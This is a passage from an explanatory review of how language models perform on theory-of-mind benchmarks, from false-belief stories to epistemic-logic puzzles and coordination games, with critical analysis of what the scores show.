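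When models had to list the people who knew something, they more often included someone who had missed it than left out someone who had heard it. This looks like the curse of knowledge, since the model had read the whole conversation and assumed Kailey knew what was in it. But the direction of the error depends on the question format. Models were more likely to wrongly deny that someone knew something when answering yes-or-no questions than when making lists. In the lists, step-by-step reasoning led most models to include fewer people who had missed the information but leave out more who had heard it. Some mistakes could also come from copying words, because Kim and colleagues deliberately made the wrong answers to the free-response question overlap more with the wording of the conversation than the right ones. A model that reuses nearby words will then say "golden retriever" whether or not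 it has inferred anything about what Kailey knows.

*FANToM* also shows how exposure to a test can raise scores. Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5 XL, a much weaker Google model than GPT-4, on some of the conversations and tested it on new topics. It matched people on individual question types and got every question right in 53.7% of sets, twice GPT-4's best score. This doesn't mean that Flan-T5 XL understood people better than GPT-4 did, so a high score is weaker evidence of understanding if the developer may have trained the model on similar items.

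### Higher orders

*HI-TOM* extends the Sally and Anne format to five people, who enter a room together, move an object in turn and leave one by one. Half the stories contain messages, which may be false. In one story, Aiden puts a pear in a blue crate and leaves. Isabella then moves the pear to a red chest and leaves last. Afterwards, Aiden announces to everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer.

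In one of the benchmark's stories, Aiden tells Isabella that the pear is in the blue drawer, and the model has to say where Aiden thinks Isabella thinks it is. Under the rules supplied with the story, a listener believes a speaker only if the speaker left the room after she did. Isabella left after Aiden, so she doesn't believe him and still thinks the pear is in the red chest. But the rules also say that speakers expect every listener to believe them, so the intended answer is the blue drawer. Without that second rule, a reader could reasonably object that Aiden knows Isabella stayed behind and could see for herself. The question's measure of second-order reasoning therefore depends partly on the model accepting the rule.

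GPT-4 got about 59% of *HI-TOM* questions right in 2023. Its fourth-order score was near zero when an answer counted only if the model had also correctly answered every lower-order question about the same story. Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed about as well as adults on their higher-order questions, and better than adults at the highest order, which is the fifth on the count used here. Differences between the tests could explain some of the gap. Street and colleagues had people and models judge statements about short handwritten stories as true or false, so guessing gets half of them right. *HI-TOM* offers up to 15 answers and requires the model to follow a long series of moves. Neither result gives a general limit on the number of orders GPT-4 could handle.

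Small models still do poorly on *HI-TOM*. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, which scored 33% to 41%. Two reached about 60% after seeing answers to other questions from the same group of stories. The answers may have revealed the test's conventions or just useful facts about the stories.

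### Stories chosen because a model fails them

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of familiar stories by generating new ones for each model. Its program, ExploreToM, tracks every character's beliefs as events happen and includes situations that older tests left out, such as Diane secretly watching Beth salt an apple. The program adds a few events at a time, tests the model on each partial story, and gives priority to extending those on which the model does badly. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-order questions was as low as 9% for stories in which people move objects between containers and rooms, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on another type of story.

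Because the program was looking for failures, these scores show that it could find stories GPT-4o fails on, but they are weak evidence of how often GPT-4o would fail on unselected stories. Even after this selection, GPT-4o got 77% on one type of story. The scores are not directly comparable between models because each model had its own set of stories. Sclar and colleagues also found that models had trouble keeping track of the physical facts, and a model that has lost track of an object can't reliably tell who knows where it is.

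### Predicting what an uninformed person will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories, which contain hardly anything to keep track of. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

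| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

Stronger models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (which Gu and colleagues added in a later version) scored above 95% on the awareness question, but at least 30 points lower on predicting behaviour. The exception was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, which scored 84.1% on predicting behaviour.

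GPT-3.5 scored 7.6% on a question with two answers, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It consistently predicted what Mary would do if she knew about the mould. The curse of knowledge would produce this error, but a model might also choose "report the mould" because it sounds responsible.

Saxena and colleagues found an even larger gap in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. (Gu and colleagues put its awareness score at around 88%, so the exact gap depends on the set-up.) A reminder of the character's mental state raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, so much of the problem was that the model did not use a fact it could state when making its prediction. More than a third of its predictions were still wrong with the reminder, and not knowing what Mary knows cannot explain those errors. The gap was smaller on another benchmark, OpenToM, at most 8.5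 points for the same three models, though the questions there are less closely matched.

Plain false-belief stories are nearly solved too, at least when nobody has searched for difficult ones. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 scored at or above the human level on false-belief tests. The low scores on *FANToM* and ExploreToM come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

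### Are the benchmarks broken?

In a 2025 position paper, *Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues object to what researchers infer from these tests. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is the ability to report another agent's belief correctly when asked, from functional theory of mind, which is choosing the action that this belief calls for. In the van negotiation, a buyer's agent that says the seller doesn't know the limit, and then writes the limit in its next message, would pass a literal test but fail a functional one.

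A psychologist can draw wider conclusions from a child's answer about Sally because people are fairly consistent, and someone who can say where Sally will look can usually also hide the marble from her. Riemer and colleagues argue that models lack this consistency, so we cannot infer from a correct answer how a model will act. They found that many open models could predict a partner's moves in simple games but failed to respond well to them. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven newer models averaged 45% on belief probes for a set of hard household tasks, but none completed any of those tasks in all three attempts.

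*SimpleToM* supports the argument only in part. It shows that the same model can give two inconsistent answers, which undermines the assumption of consistency, but it does not measure how the model itself acts. In its behaviour question, the model only predicts what Mary will do about the crisps. Riemer and colleagues would class a correct prediction as literal theory of mind.

One reply from defenders of the tests is that an altered story may no longer have a single right answer, which is a fair complaint about some of Ullman's stories. In one, John hears about the move from Mark by phone and believes it, but the text still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. Ullman also concedes that the version with the cat on the containers might expose a weakness in understanding scenes. But the story in which Sam fills the bag herself is clear. *Understanding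 Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a language model has never seen a transparent bag, but the model did not need to have seen one, because Ullman's story explains that you can see what is inside.

People also make mistakes on these tests. The graduate students in *FANToM* got four of their 32 sets wrong. Ullman did not give his altered stories to any people, so there is no human error rate on them to compare with GPT-3.5's. Models should therefore not be expected to answer perfectly, although probably few adults would think that Sam is fooled by a label she wrote herself.

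The most important reply is that a correct answer is still evidence of something. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suggest testing models the way researchers test animals, by ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the computations behind the answers of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They found one group of components that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another that retrieves the answer. The first group also responds to stories about outdated photographs. So the model does more than repeat a memorized ending, but part of its computation is not specific to minds.

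This would probably not satisfy Ullman, who holds that one can accept these tests for children and still doubt a machine that passes them, because we may take into account how the machine produces its answers. Kosinski cites Turing's view that the difference has no practical meaning. The question is narrower for someone deploying a language agent. A mechanism that detects out-of-date photographs would be adequate for tracking what the seller has been told, if it also worked in the middle of a negotiation.

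### What a score allows one to infer

A model that answers 95% of *SimpleToM*'s awareness questions correctly can very probably tell that a seller's agent has not seen the buyer's private instructions, since this is no harder than the question about Mary and the crisps. If a buyer's agent built on that model still reveals the price limit, it is unlikely to have done so because it couldn't work out what the seller knows. The owner should instead check whether the agent considered what the seller knows at all, and what it was trying to achieve by mentioning the limit.

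The high score is a much weaker reason to expect no leak. In all of these question tests except *EnactToM*'s probes, the model reads about other people from outside. It has no secret to keep and no deal to close, and the experimenter has already picked the one person whose knowledge matters. The buyer's agent has to realise unprompted that the seller's knowledge matters, in a context that also contains the van's description, the owner's wishes and twenty earlier messages.

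A low score can be informative too, if the model correctly answered factual questions about the same story and the intended answer doesn't depend on a special rule. Scores far below chance are especially useful because they show which wrong answer the model tends to give. If a model consistently predicts that uninformed people will act on information that it has and they don't, its owner has good reason to check its messages to other agents for the same mistake.

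## Puzzles generated from epistemic logic

Some disputes over story tests are about the right answer. Puzzles like the muddy children avoid this because a program can compute the answer by listing the possible worlds and deleting those the clues exclude. An experimenter can set the difficulty exactly by choosing how many agents there are, who sees whom, and how many rounds of answers an agent needs before it can know. The program can produce any number of new puzzles, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the one it gets, though it may have been trained on many similar ones.

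### How events change what agents know

Possible worlds describe what agents know at one moment, and dynamic epistemic logic adds rules for how events change that knowledge. The simplest event is a truthful public announcement, after which everyone discards the worlds where the announcement is false. The father's statement to the muddy children and the children's answers of "I don't know" both worked this way. Van Ditmarsch notes in *Muddy Waters* (2025) that such puzzles tend to follow the same pattern, with an announcement and then rounds of answers.

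Private events can increase the number of possible worlds, whereas public announcements can only reduce it. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) gives an example in which Ayla flips a coin and hides the result from Blair, who sees that Ayla knows it. One world becomes two, heads and tails, and only Ayla can tell them apart. In general, the logic pairs each existing world with each event that could have happened in it. An agent can tell two pairs apart if it can tell apart either their worlds or their events.

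### A puzzle with partial views

Suppose that at least two of three agents, A, B and C, have a mark on their backs. A sees only B, B sees only C, and C sees both A and B. All of this is common knowledge. In fact A and B are marked and C is not. In each round, the agents simultaneously say whether they know their own status.

At most one agent is unmarked, so anyone who sees an unmarked agent knows that she herself is marked. Anyone who sees only marked agents cannot tell yet. That determines who would know in round 1 in each of the four possible worlds:

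| Marked agents | Unmarked agent | Who sees the unmarked agent and so knows |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (the actual world) | C | B |
| A and C | B | A and C |
| B and C | A | C |
| All three | None | Nobody |

B alone says "I know", which leaves only the first row. A does not see C, but she can reason that B must have seen an unmarked agent and that B sees only C, so C is unmarked. A must therefore be marked.

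The rule that solves the standard puzzle gives the wrong answer here. In the standard puzzle, everyone sees everyone else. If k agents are marked and the announcement is "at least q", the marked agents first know in round k − q + 1 and the unmarked agents know one round later. Here k and q are both 2, so the rule predicts that marked agents know in round 1. A did not know then, so someone who applied the rule would conclude that she is unmarked. Mistaking who sees whom would also lead to the wrong answer. If B saw only A instead of only C, B's "I know" would mean that A was the unmarked agent.

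### MindGames

*MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) was an early test of language models on puzzles generated from epistemic logic. A program wrote puzzles about two to four people in scenarios involving muddy foreheads, a mirror, thirst or face-down cards. Each puzzle included public announcements and a conclusion such as "Alice can know whether Bob is muddy". The model had to say whether the conclusion was true, and a logic solver determined the correct answer.

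OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to chance, and the larger models were not clearly better than the smaller ones. Two language researchers averaged 94% on a sample, and most of their errors came from confusing "know whether" with "know that". On 20 puzzles, GPT-3.5 got 12 right and GPT-4 got 14. Random guessing would score at least 14 about 6% of the time, so these results are weak evidence about either model's ability. A more revealing result is that GPT-4 denied that Robert could know whether everyone was muddy, although the puzzle contained a public announcement that not everyone was.

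Models can find shortcuts in the puzzles even when the answer key is correct. Sileo and Lernould trained a small text classifier on 11,200 of the puzzles, and it reached 83% accuracy on others. They assumed that the puzzles it answered confidently contained superficial cues. They also note that people might be reluctant to say a logic solver has a theory of mind, even though it gets every puzzle right.

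### Ten agents and seven stories

*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark to separate a puzzle's familiarity from its difficulty. The model plays one of ten agents and must say whether its agent has the mark, answering "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". A single prompt contains the announcement, what the agent sees and what everyone answered in earlier rounds.

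Three of the stories are classics, about muddy children, wise men in coloured hats and islanders with blue eyes. Gabay and colleagues invented the other four, about gymnasts who may have reached a final, patients with test results, tenants whose flats have had a safety inspection, and singers hoping to make a list of rising talents. Each story has 100 puzzles with full views, in which every agent sees all the others, and 100 with partial views, in which a random table determines who sees whom, for a total of 1,400 puzzles. The numbers are the same in every story, so only the wording differs.

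They scored the answers with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 for "Yes" is high only if most of the model's "Yes" answers are right and the model finds most of the cases where "Yes" is right. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "No".

| Model | Classic stories, full views | Classic stories, partial views | New stories, full views | New stories, partial views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
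| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

New wording barely mattered with full views, a better result than earlier research suggested, but partial views mattered a great deal. The correct answer in these puzzles was "Yes" 60% of the time, so tossing a coin would score about 0.49 and always answering "Yes" would score 0.375. GPT-5 scored below both of these baselines on the classic stories.

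A model could score that low through caution as well as through bad inferences. Gabay and colleagues asked only about the first round in which the agent can work out its status, because in later rounds the agent's own earlier answers would reveal it. "I don't know" is therefore never correct, and a model that often chose it would score very low even if all its other answers were right. Macro F1 does not distinguish such a model from one that is confidently wrong.

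### Does the drop show pattern-based reasoning?

Gabay and colleagues attribute the results largely to what they call pattern-based reasoning, in which a model recognises a puzzle as a variant of a familiar template and applies the template's solution. They contrast this with epistemic reasoning, in which the model derives the answer from what the agents see and say. Eliminating worlds works the same way with full and partial views, so they argue that a model doing this should not depend so heavily on full views.

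They are right that the full-view scores are weak evidence of epistemic reasoning. In the round they ask about, the right answer with full views is always "No" if somebody has already claimed to know, and "Yes" otherwise. A model could get every full-view item right without considering what anyone sees. With partial views this shortcut fails, as it does for A in the example above.

The drop is harder to interpret because the partial-view puzzles also take more work. Gierasimczuk and Szymanik (2011), in *A Note on a Generalization of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, show that with full views a reasoner can ignore which children are muddy and track only how many. For ten children this takes 21 states instead of 1,024 worlds. Counting this way is sound reasoning, not just a remembered trick. With partial views the children are no longer interchangeable. The announcement "at least eight of ten" leaves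 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 worlds, and a solver has to work out which of the ten agents would know in each one, which takes 560 checks for the first round alone. A model that understood the procedure but made occasional slips would also do much worse here. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) supports this explanation, since the main difficulty for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on long logic proofs was keeping a consistent overall state across hundreds of steps.

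The partial-view condition was also the only one with a fixed announcement and round. Gabay and colleagues always used "at least eight" and asked about round 3, the earliest round that requires reasoning about what agents conclude from one another. The full-view puzzles covered many announcements and rounds, including easy ones.

An example printed in the paper shows both how the partial-view puzzles work and a flaw in them. Child 0 sees that children 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 are muddy and that child 9 is clean. In round 1, children 4, 5, 6 and 7 say they know their status, and in round 2 children 2 and 3 do as well. Child 0 can work out its own status from the answer of child 3, who sees only children 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. If all five were muddy, child 3 could not rule out being the only clean child. So child 3 must see a clean face, which can only be child 8's, since the other four are muddy. Children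 8 and 9 are then the two clean ones, and child 0 is muddy.

The flaw concerns round 1, when children 4 to 7 know their status because the random table lets them see their own foreheads. But the same prompt restricts the children to what they observe about "the other children". Child 5 sees no other children, so on that reading child 5 could not have known anything in round 1. A model that detected the contradiction might reasonably answer "I don't know". Most of the partial-view puzzles probably have this problem, because the table is random for everyone except the model's own agent.

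It might also help explain why GPT-5 did better on the new stories. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the classic stories trigger misleading associations. One could be that nobody can see their own forehead, hat or eyes. In two of the new stories, the agents read about one another on a sheet of results, where finding their own name would be less strange.

The case for pattern-based reasoning is stronger in studies where the altered puzzles are no harder than the originals. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variations on 25 well-known puzzles. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the variations, often repeating the original solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports similar failures on versions made trivial, even when the models could solve problems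 with the same logic in different wording. These failures cannot be explained by the puzzles requiring too much work. However, most of the puzzles are not about what agents know.

A similar test would be easy to build for the muddy children puzzle. Gierasimczuk and Szymanik point out that if the father announces that an even number of children are muddy, each child can count the muddy faces among the others and know at once whether they are muddy too. If a model still went through rounds of "I don't know", it would be following the template of the standard puzzle. If it answered this version correctly but failed on versions with partial views, it would more likely be losing track of the possible worlds.

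### The models left out

Gabay and colleagues tested nine models but dropped five that scored 46% to 52% on the full-view muddy children puzzles, where guessing "Yes" or "No" at random gives 50%. Of those five, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% and OLMo 3 7B answered "No" 99% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 may be able to solve the muddy children puzzle despite its score. The prompt asked for the answer first and the explanation on a new line, and the scoring used only the first line. All four models that remained in the analysis work through a problem before they begin their visible answer. Claude Opus 4.6 can also do this, but its score looks like that of a model that had to answer immediately.

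There seem to be no published results on this benchmark for newer models or for models that can use tools. Gabay and colleagues leave tool use to future work. Their solver is a few dozen lines long, so a model that can write and run code could probably reproduce it. A good score would then show that the model can translate the story into worlds and views, but not that it tracks other agents' knowledge when it has no reason to write a program.

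### What is hard for any reasoner

Given a list of all the worlds, checking what agents know after a series of public announcements takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the list. Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2013) that checking becomes PSPACE-complete with private events. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. De Haan and van de Pol showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete even with only two agents and three basic facts, and even if every event is like Ayla's coin flip, where everybody knows who learned the answer.

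A prompt usually gives some facts and specifies who can observe what, as Gabay and colleagues' prompts do, and rarely lists the worlds. In *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) studied a compact description of this kind and found that model checking is then PSPACE-complete even without announcements. It is this hard because a few lines can describe an enormous number of worlds, with thirty yes-or-no facts allowing more than a billion.

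These results concern worst-case growth. They suggest that a model which succeeds with ten agents by working through every world will eventually fail as the group grows. At some point any reasoner has to approximate or exploit some regularity. The results do not explain a failure on a puzzle with 56 worlds, which a computer solves almost instantly.

*Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) studies an observer who watches a series of actions and then judges a statement about beliefs. The problem is hard even when the statement has a single layer of belief, so the number of layers is not the main source of the difficulty. The problem becomes manageable if there are few actions and few possible events in each. With e possible events per action and u actions, the number of possible worlds can grow by a factor of up to eᵘ. A public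 announcement has one possible event, so it adds no worlds. Twenty private messages that each may or may not have been sent could multiply the worlds by 2²⁰, or about a million.

People keep track of others' beliefs every day without such calculations. Van de Pol and colleagues suggest that real situations may involve few enough events to be manageable, but regard this as an open empirical question. People can still find higher-order questions difficult for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

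### What the puzzles leave out

Gabay and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles contain no private announcements, deception or strategic communication. In theory, these are the events that make reasoning about knowledge hardest. In the van negotiation, the seller's agent might consult its owner between offers, and the buyer's agent would have to consider what the owner may have told the seller's agent. The ten-agent puzzles contain nothing like this, because every answer is public.

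Deleting the worlds in which an announcement is false is safe only if the announcement is true. A listener who did this after a lie would delete the actual world and be left with false beliefs. To handle lies, she would need some way to doubt the speaker and to take back earlier conclusions.

The agents in the puzzles also have no reason to mislead one another, so when one says "I don't know", the others can always rule out the worlds in which it would have known. When a buyer's agent says it doesn't know the most its owner would pay, the seller's agent has to consider whether a buyer's agent that did know would say the same thing before it can draw a similar inference.

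## Games and team tasks that require acting on a partner's ignorance

In games and team tasks, an agent has information that its partner lacks, and it does well only if its moves account for that. In a logic puzzle, by contrast, a model only has to answer a question about what some agent could know. Games and team tasks come closer to testing functional theory of mind than questions about Sally or Mary do. Their results are also harder to interpret, because an agent can lose for reasons unrelated to its partner's knowledge, such as forgetting a rule or running out of turns.

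### One writer for both characters

In many early simulations of social life with language models, a single model wrote the whole conversation and could see both characters' goals and secrets. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how much this setup inflates the models' performance. They took 90 scenarios, such as the sale of an antique chair for which the seller asks $100 and the buyer hopes to pay $80, and cast five pairs of characters in each. In one version, a single model wrote both parts. In another, two copies of the model each played one character and saw only that character's goal and secrets. In a third, the two copies could also see each other's goals and secrets. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

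| Model | Separate agents | Separate agents that see each other's goals | One writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

When separate agents could see the other character's goals, the gap between them and a single writer shrank by about a third for GPT-3.5 and by nearly nine-tenths for Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI. Private information was therefore only part of the problem for GPT-3.5. A single writer also has no opponent. In the bargaining scenarios it closed a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents. Zhou and colleagues consider the characters it scripted too agreeable. Some of the agents that walked away may have been right to, if the price was bad.

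In the version with visible goals, each agent saw both goals in its prompt but was still told that only it could see its own goal. So each agent knew both goals but had reason to think that the other did not. The scores may therefore understate how well the agents would have done if the goals had been common knowledge.

The effect of letting one writer see what both characters know is easiest to see when two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. A single writer who could see both lists of friends brought up the shared name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. In one script, a guest soon asks whether the other knows Jacob, the only person on both lists. Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on these scripts and had it play single characters again. The trained model copied the scripts' style but lacked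 the knowledge behind it. One trained agent asked a stranger about Chris and then about Demetrius, neither of whom was on the stranger's list. The share of bargaining scenarios that ended in a deal rose from 30% to 93%, probably more because the scripts were agreeable than because the model bargained better.

GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but the problem with the method remains. A developer who trains agents on conversations in which one model wrote every part may teach them to speak as if they could see their partner's information. Success in a simulation where one model writes every part is also no evidence that separate agents could succeed.

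### A tailor, a surgeon and four words

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which the right move depends on what the partner knows. The game is called the Epistemic (A)symmetry Schelling Task, or EAST. "Schelling" refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people who cannot communicate converge on a choice that stands out. In one scenario, one copy of a model plays a tailor and another plays a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", each in its own random order. They cannot communicate, and they win if they choose the same word.

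| Condition | What the players know about each other | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession, and both know this | Stitches |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon does not know who the partner is. Each knows which of them has this information | Scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession, and both know this | Bicycle |

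When the players know each other's professions, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both. When only the tailor knows his partner's profession, the surgeon cannot look for a word that suits both. But she knows that her partner knows she is a surgeon, so she can expect the most surgical word. The tailor has to work this out and choose "scalpel". If he chooses "stitches", he is relying on a fact about himself that she doesn't know. The buyer's agent makes the same mistake when it assumes that the seller knows its price limit.

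Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, from an open model with a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played ten scenarios in all three conditions with three prompts, for a total of 90 games. In one prompt, the researchers asked only for a word. In another, they asked the model to think step by step, and in the third, they asked it to think about what the other player would do given what each player knew.

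Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game in the symmetric and asymmetric conditions, whatever the prompt. Most other models chose it in fewer than half of symmetric games and about 20% to 30% of asymmetric ones. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed with the two general prompts. They succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the third prompt, which told them to consider what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in this condition without that prompt.

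Most models' success rate of 20% to 30% under asymmetry is compatible with a tailor that makes no use of what it knows about the surgeon's ignorance. If both players picked words at random, they would both choose "scalpel" in one game in sixteen. But the surgeon can get the right answer by thinking only of herself, since "scalpel" is also the word most closely tied to her own profession. If she always chose it and the tailor picked at random, the pair would succeed 25% of the time. Rocca and colleagues found that most failures occurred because the player who knew more chose either its own word or the shared one.

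Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the errors in the reasoning that models wrote before losing a game. Under asymmetry, models most often misstated or ignored what the other player knew, but they rarely made mistakes about their own knowledge. One tailor contradicted the prompt by writing that the surgeon knew his profession, and chose "fabric". In the zero-knowledge condition, the most common error was to choose the word for one's own profession as if it would stand out to everybody. Models that did this often also made a mistake about what the partner knew. In many lost games, however, the model described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word.

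This is some of the most direct evidence that language models treat their own information as shared, but the test is small. Each combination of model, condition and prompt had only ten games, so a 30% success rate means three successes. Two of the ten scenarios are nearly the same, pairing a tailor and a surgeon with "fabric", "scalpel" and either "stitches" or "stitch". Nobody has tested people on the game, so it is unclear how many people playing the tailor would choose "scalpel".

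The scoring is also stricter than the rules in the prompt, under which players win if they pick the same word. Rocca and colleagues count a match as a success only if it is on the expected word. This is reasonable when a pair agrees by luck, but in the zero-knowledge condition, players of any profession can see that "stitches" goes with both "scalpel" and "fabric". Two players who choose it for that reason have coordinated sensibly, and the expected answer, "bicycle", is not obviously better.

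Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, judged the reasoning and got the best results, which raises a different concern. Its judging cannot have affected the success rates, because a program can check whether two words match. But a model that had chosen "stitches" as the word linking a tailor and a surgeon would presumably find that link natural when playing. This could have helped it in the symmetric condition. It is a less convincing explanation for its success in the asymmetric condition, where the player has to avoid the linking word.

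### Coordination when both players see the same things

A pair of agents might fail at EAST because it is bad at settling on one of several options. Tests without private information help to assess this. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Respondents either just picked an answer, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to pick the same answer as a partner. The main measure is the probability that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer, adjusted for the number of options.

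When the instruction was simply to pick, the models agreed with one another more than people did. This advantage shrank when the instruction was to coordinate. The models then remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Prompting them to choose the most culturally relevant option raised them to or above the human level.

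Models can thus agree without considering each other, because they tend to give similar answers. Agreement was higher still among models from the same family. EAST pairs each model with a copy of itself, so this similarity could explain some of its matches, and pairs of different models might do worse. More reasoning did not help OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B coordinate. After long deliberation, it sometimes chose the first option on the list, which works only if the partner sees the options in the same order.

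Aharon and colleagues also tested a mixed-motive game in which two players independently assign each disk on a board to one of themselves. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-oss-20B earned 28.5 points on average against recorded human moves, and the human side earned 18.8. The larger GPT-oss-120B also earned 28.5, but the human side earned 32.0. The larger model avoided penalties for disagreement without lowering its own score. Both players could see the whole board, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would bargain with a secret price limit.

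Groups can also fail to agree when their members have no conflicting preferences. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on a number that one of them had initially proposed. Every agent saw all the proposals in each round, and none had a preference about which number won. With no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Merely mentioning that hostile agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

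The agents in that game had enough information to agree after one round by all adopting the lowest initial proposal, but they had no shared rule for choosing. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a mechanical filter on groups of 15 agents, all running a small Llama model, with no hostile agents present. The groups agreed in 6 out of 10 trials without the filter, and in all 10 when it removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw them. A failure to agree is therefore weak evidence that agents misjudge one another's knowledge.

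Group success can be a misleading measure of how well agents reason, as in the stag hunt in *Be Careful Who You Trust*. Five agents chose in turn between "stag", which earned 4 points if at least three chose it and nothing otherwise, and "hare", which always earned 2. For some agents, the simulator secretly reversed the choice, both in the public record and in the game itself. When it did this to four of the five, the group succeeded in only 12% of rounds, though the agents' original choices would have succeeded in 78%. If all five choose "stag" and the simulator reverses four of them, only one "stag" is left and the group fails, however well the agents reason.

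An agent that had seen only "stag" reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose "stag" than one that had seen only "hare" reports, though this correlation doesn't prove that the reports caused the difference. The agents did not know how many reports were false or whose they were, so following the reports was often sensible.

The consensus games and the stag hunt don't test the coordinated attack theorem. Every message in these games arrives, even if some are false, so no agent has to wonder whether its partner received the last message.

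### Telling a partner what it cannot see

EAST forbids communication, but agents that work in a team can usually send messages and have to decide what to tell whom. The cooperative card game Hanabi makes this decision hard, because players see everyone's cards except their own and can give one another only a few hints. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play the game in groups of five. An agent that gave a hint wrote down its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down what it thought the hint meant, and a model judge compared the statements.

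A model's game score correlated at 0.76 with how well it understood the reasons for hints, and at 0.58 with how well it predicted the recipient's interpretation. Liang and colleagues conclude that first-order reasoning matters more for collaboration than second-order reasoning. With only 14 models, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance. Stronger models also tend to do better at everything, which would produce positive correlations even if theory of mind contributed nothing. The models played poorly. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 30 out of 100, equivalent to 7.5 of the game's 25 points.

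For *EnactToM*, Juneja and colleagues built a more realistic set of 300 tasks in a simulated 3D house, mostly for teams of three agents. All agents see a vague description of the task, such as getting the house ready for an inspection. The details are in private notes, which may specify which cabinet an agent should use, which rooms it cannot enter, whom it can message and how many messages it can send. The notes contain no advice on how to coordinate. A team succeeds if everything ends up in the right physical state, such as a bowl on a particular table and the fridge open.

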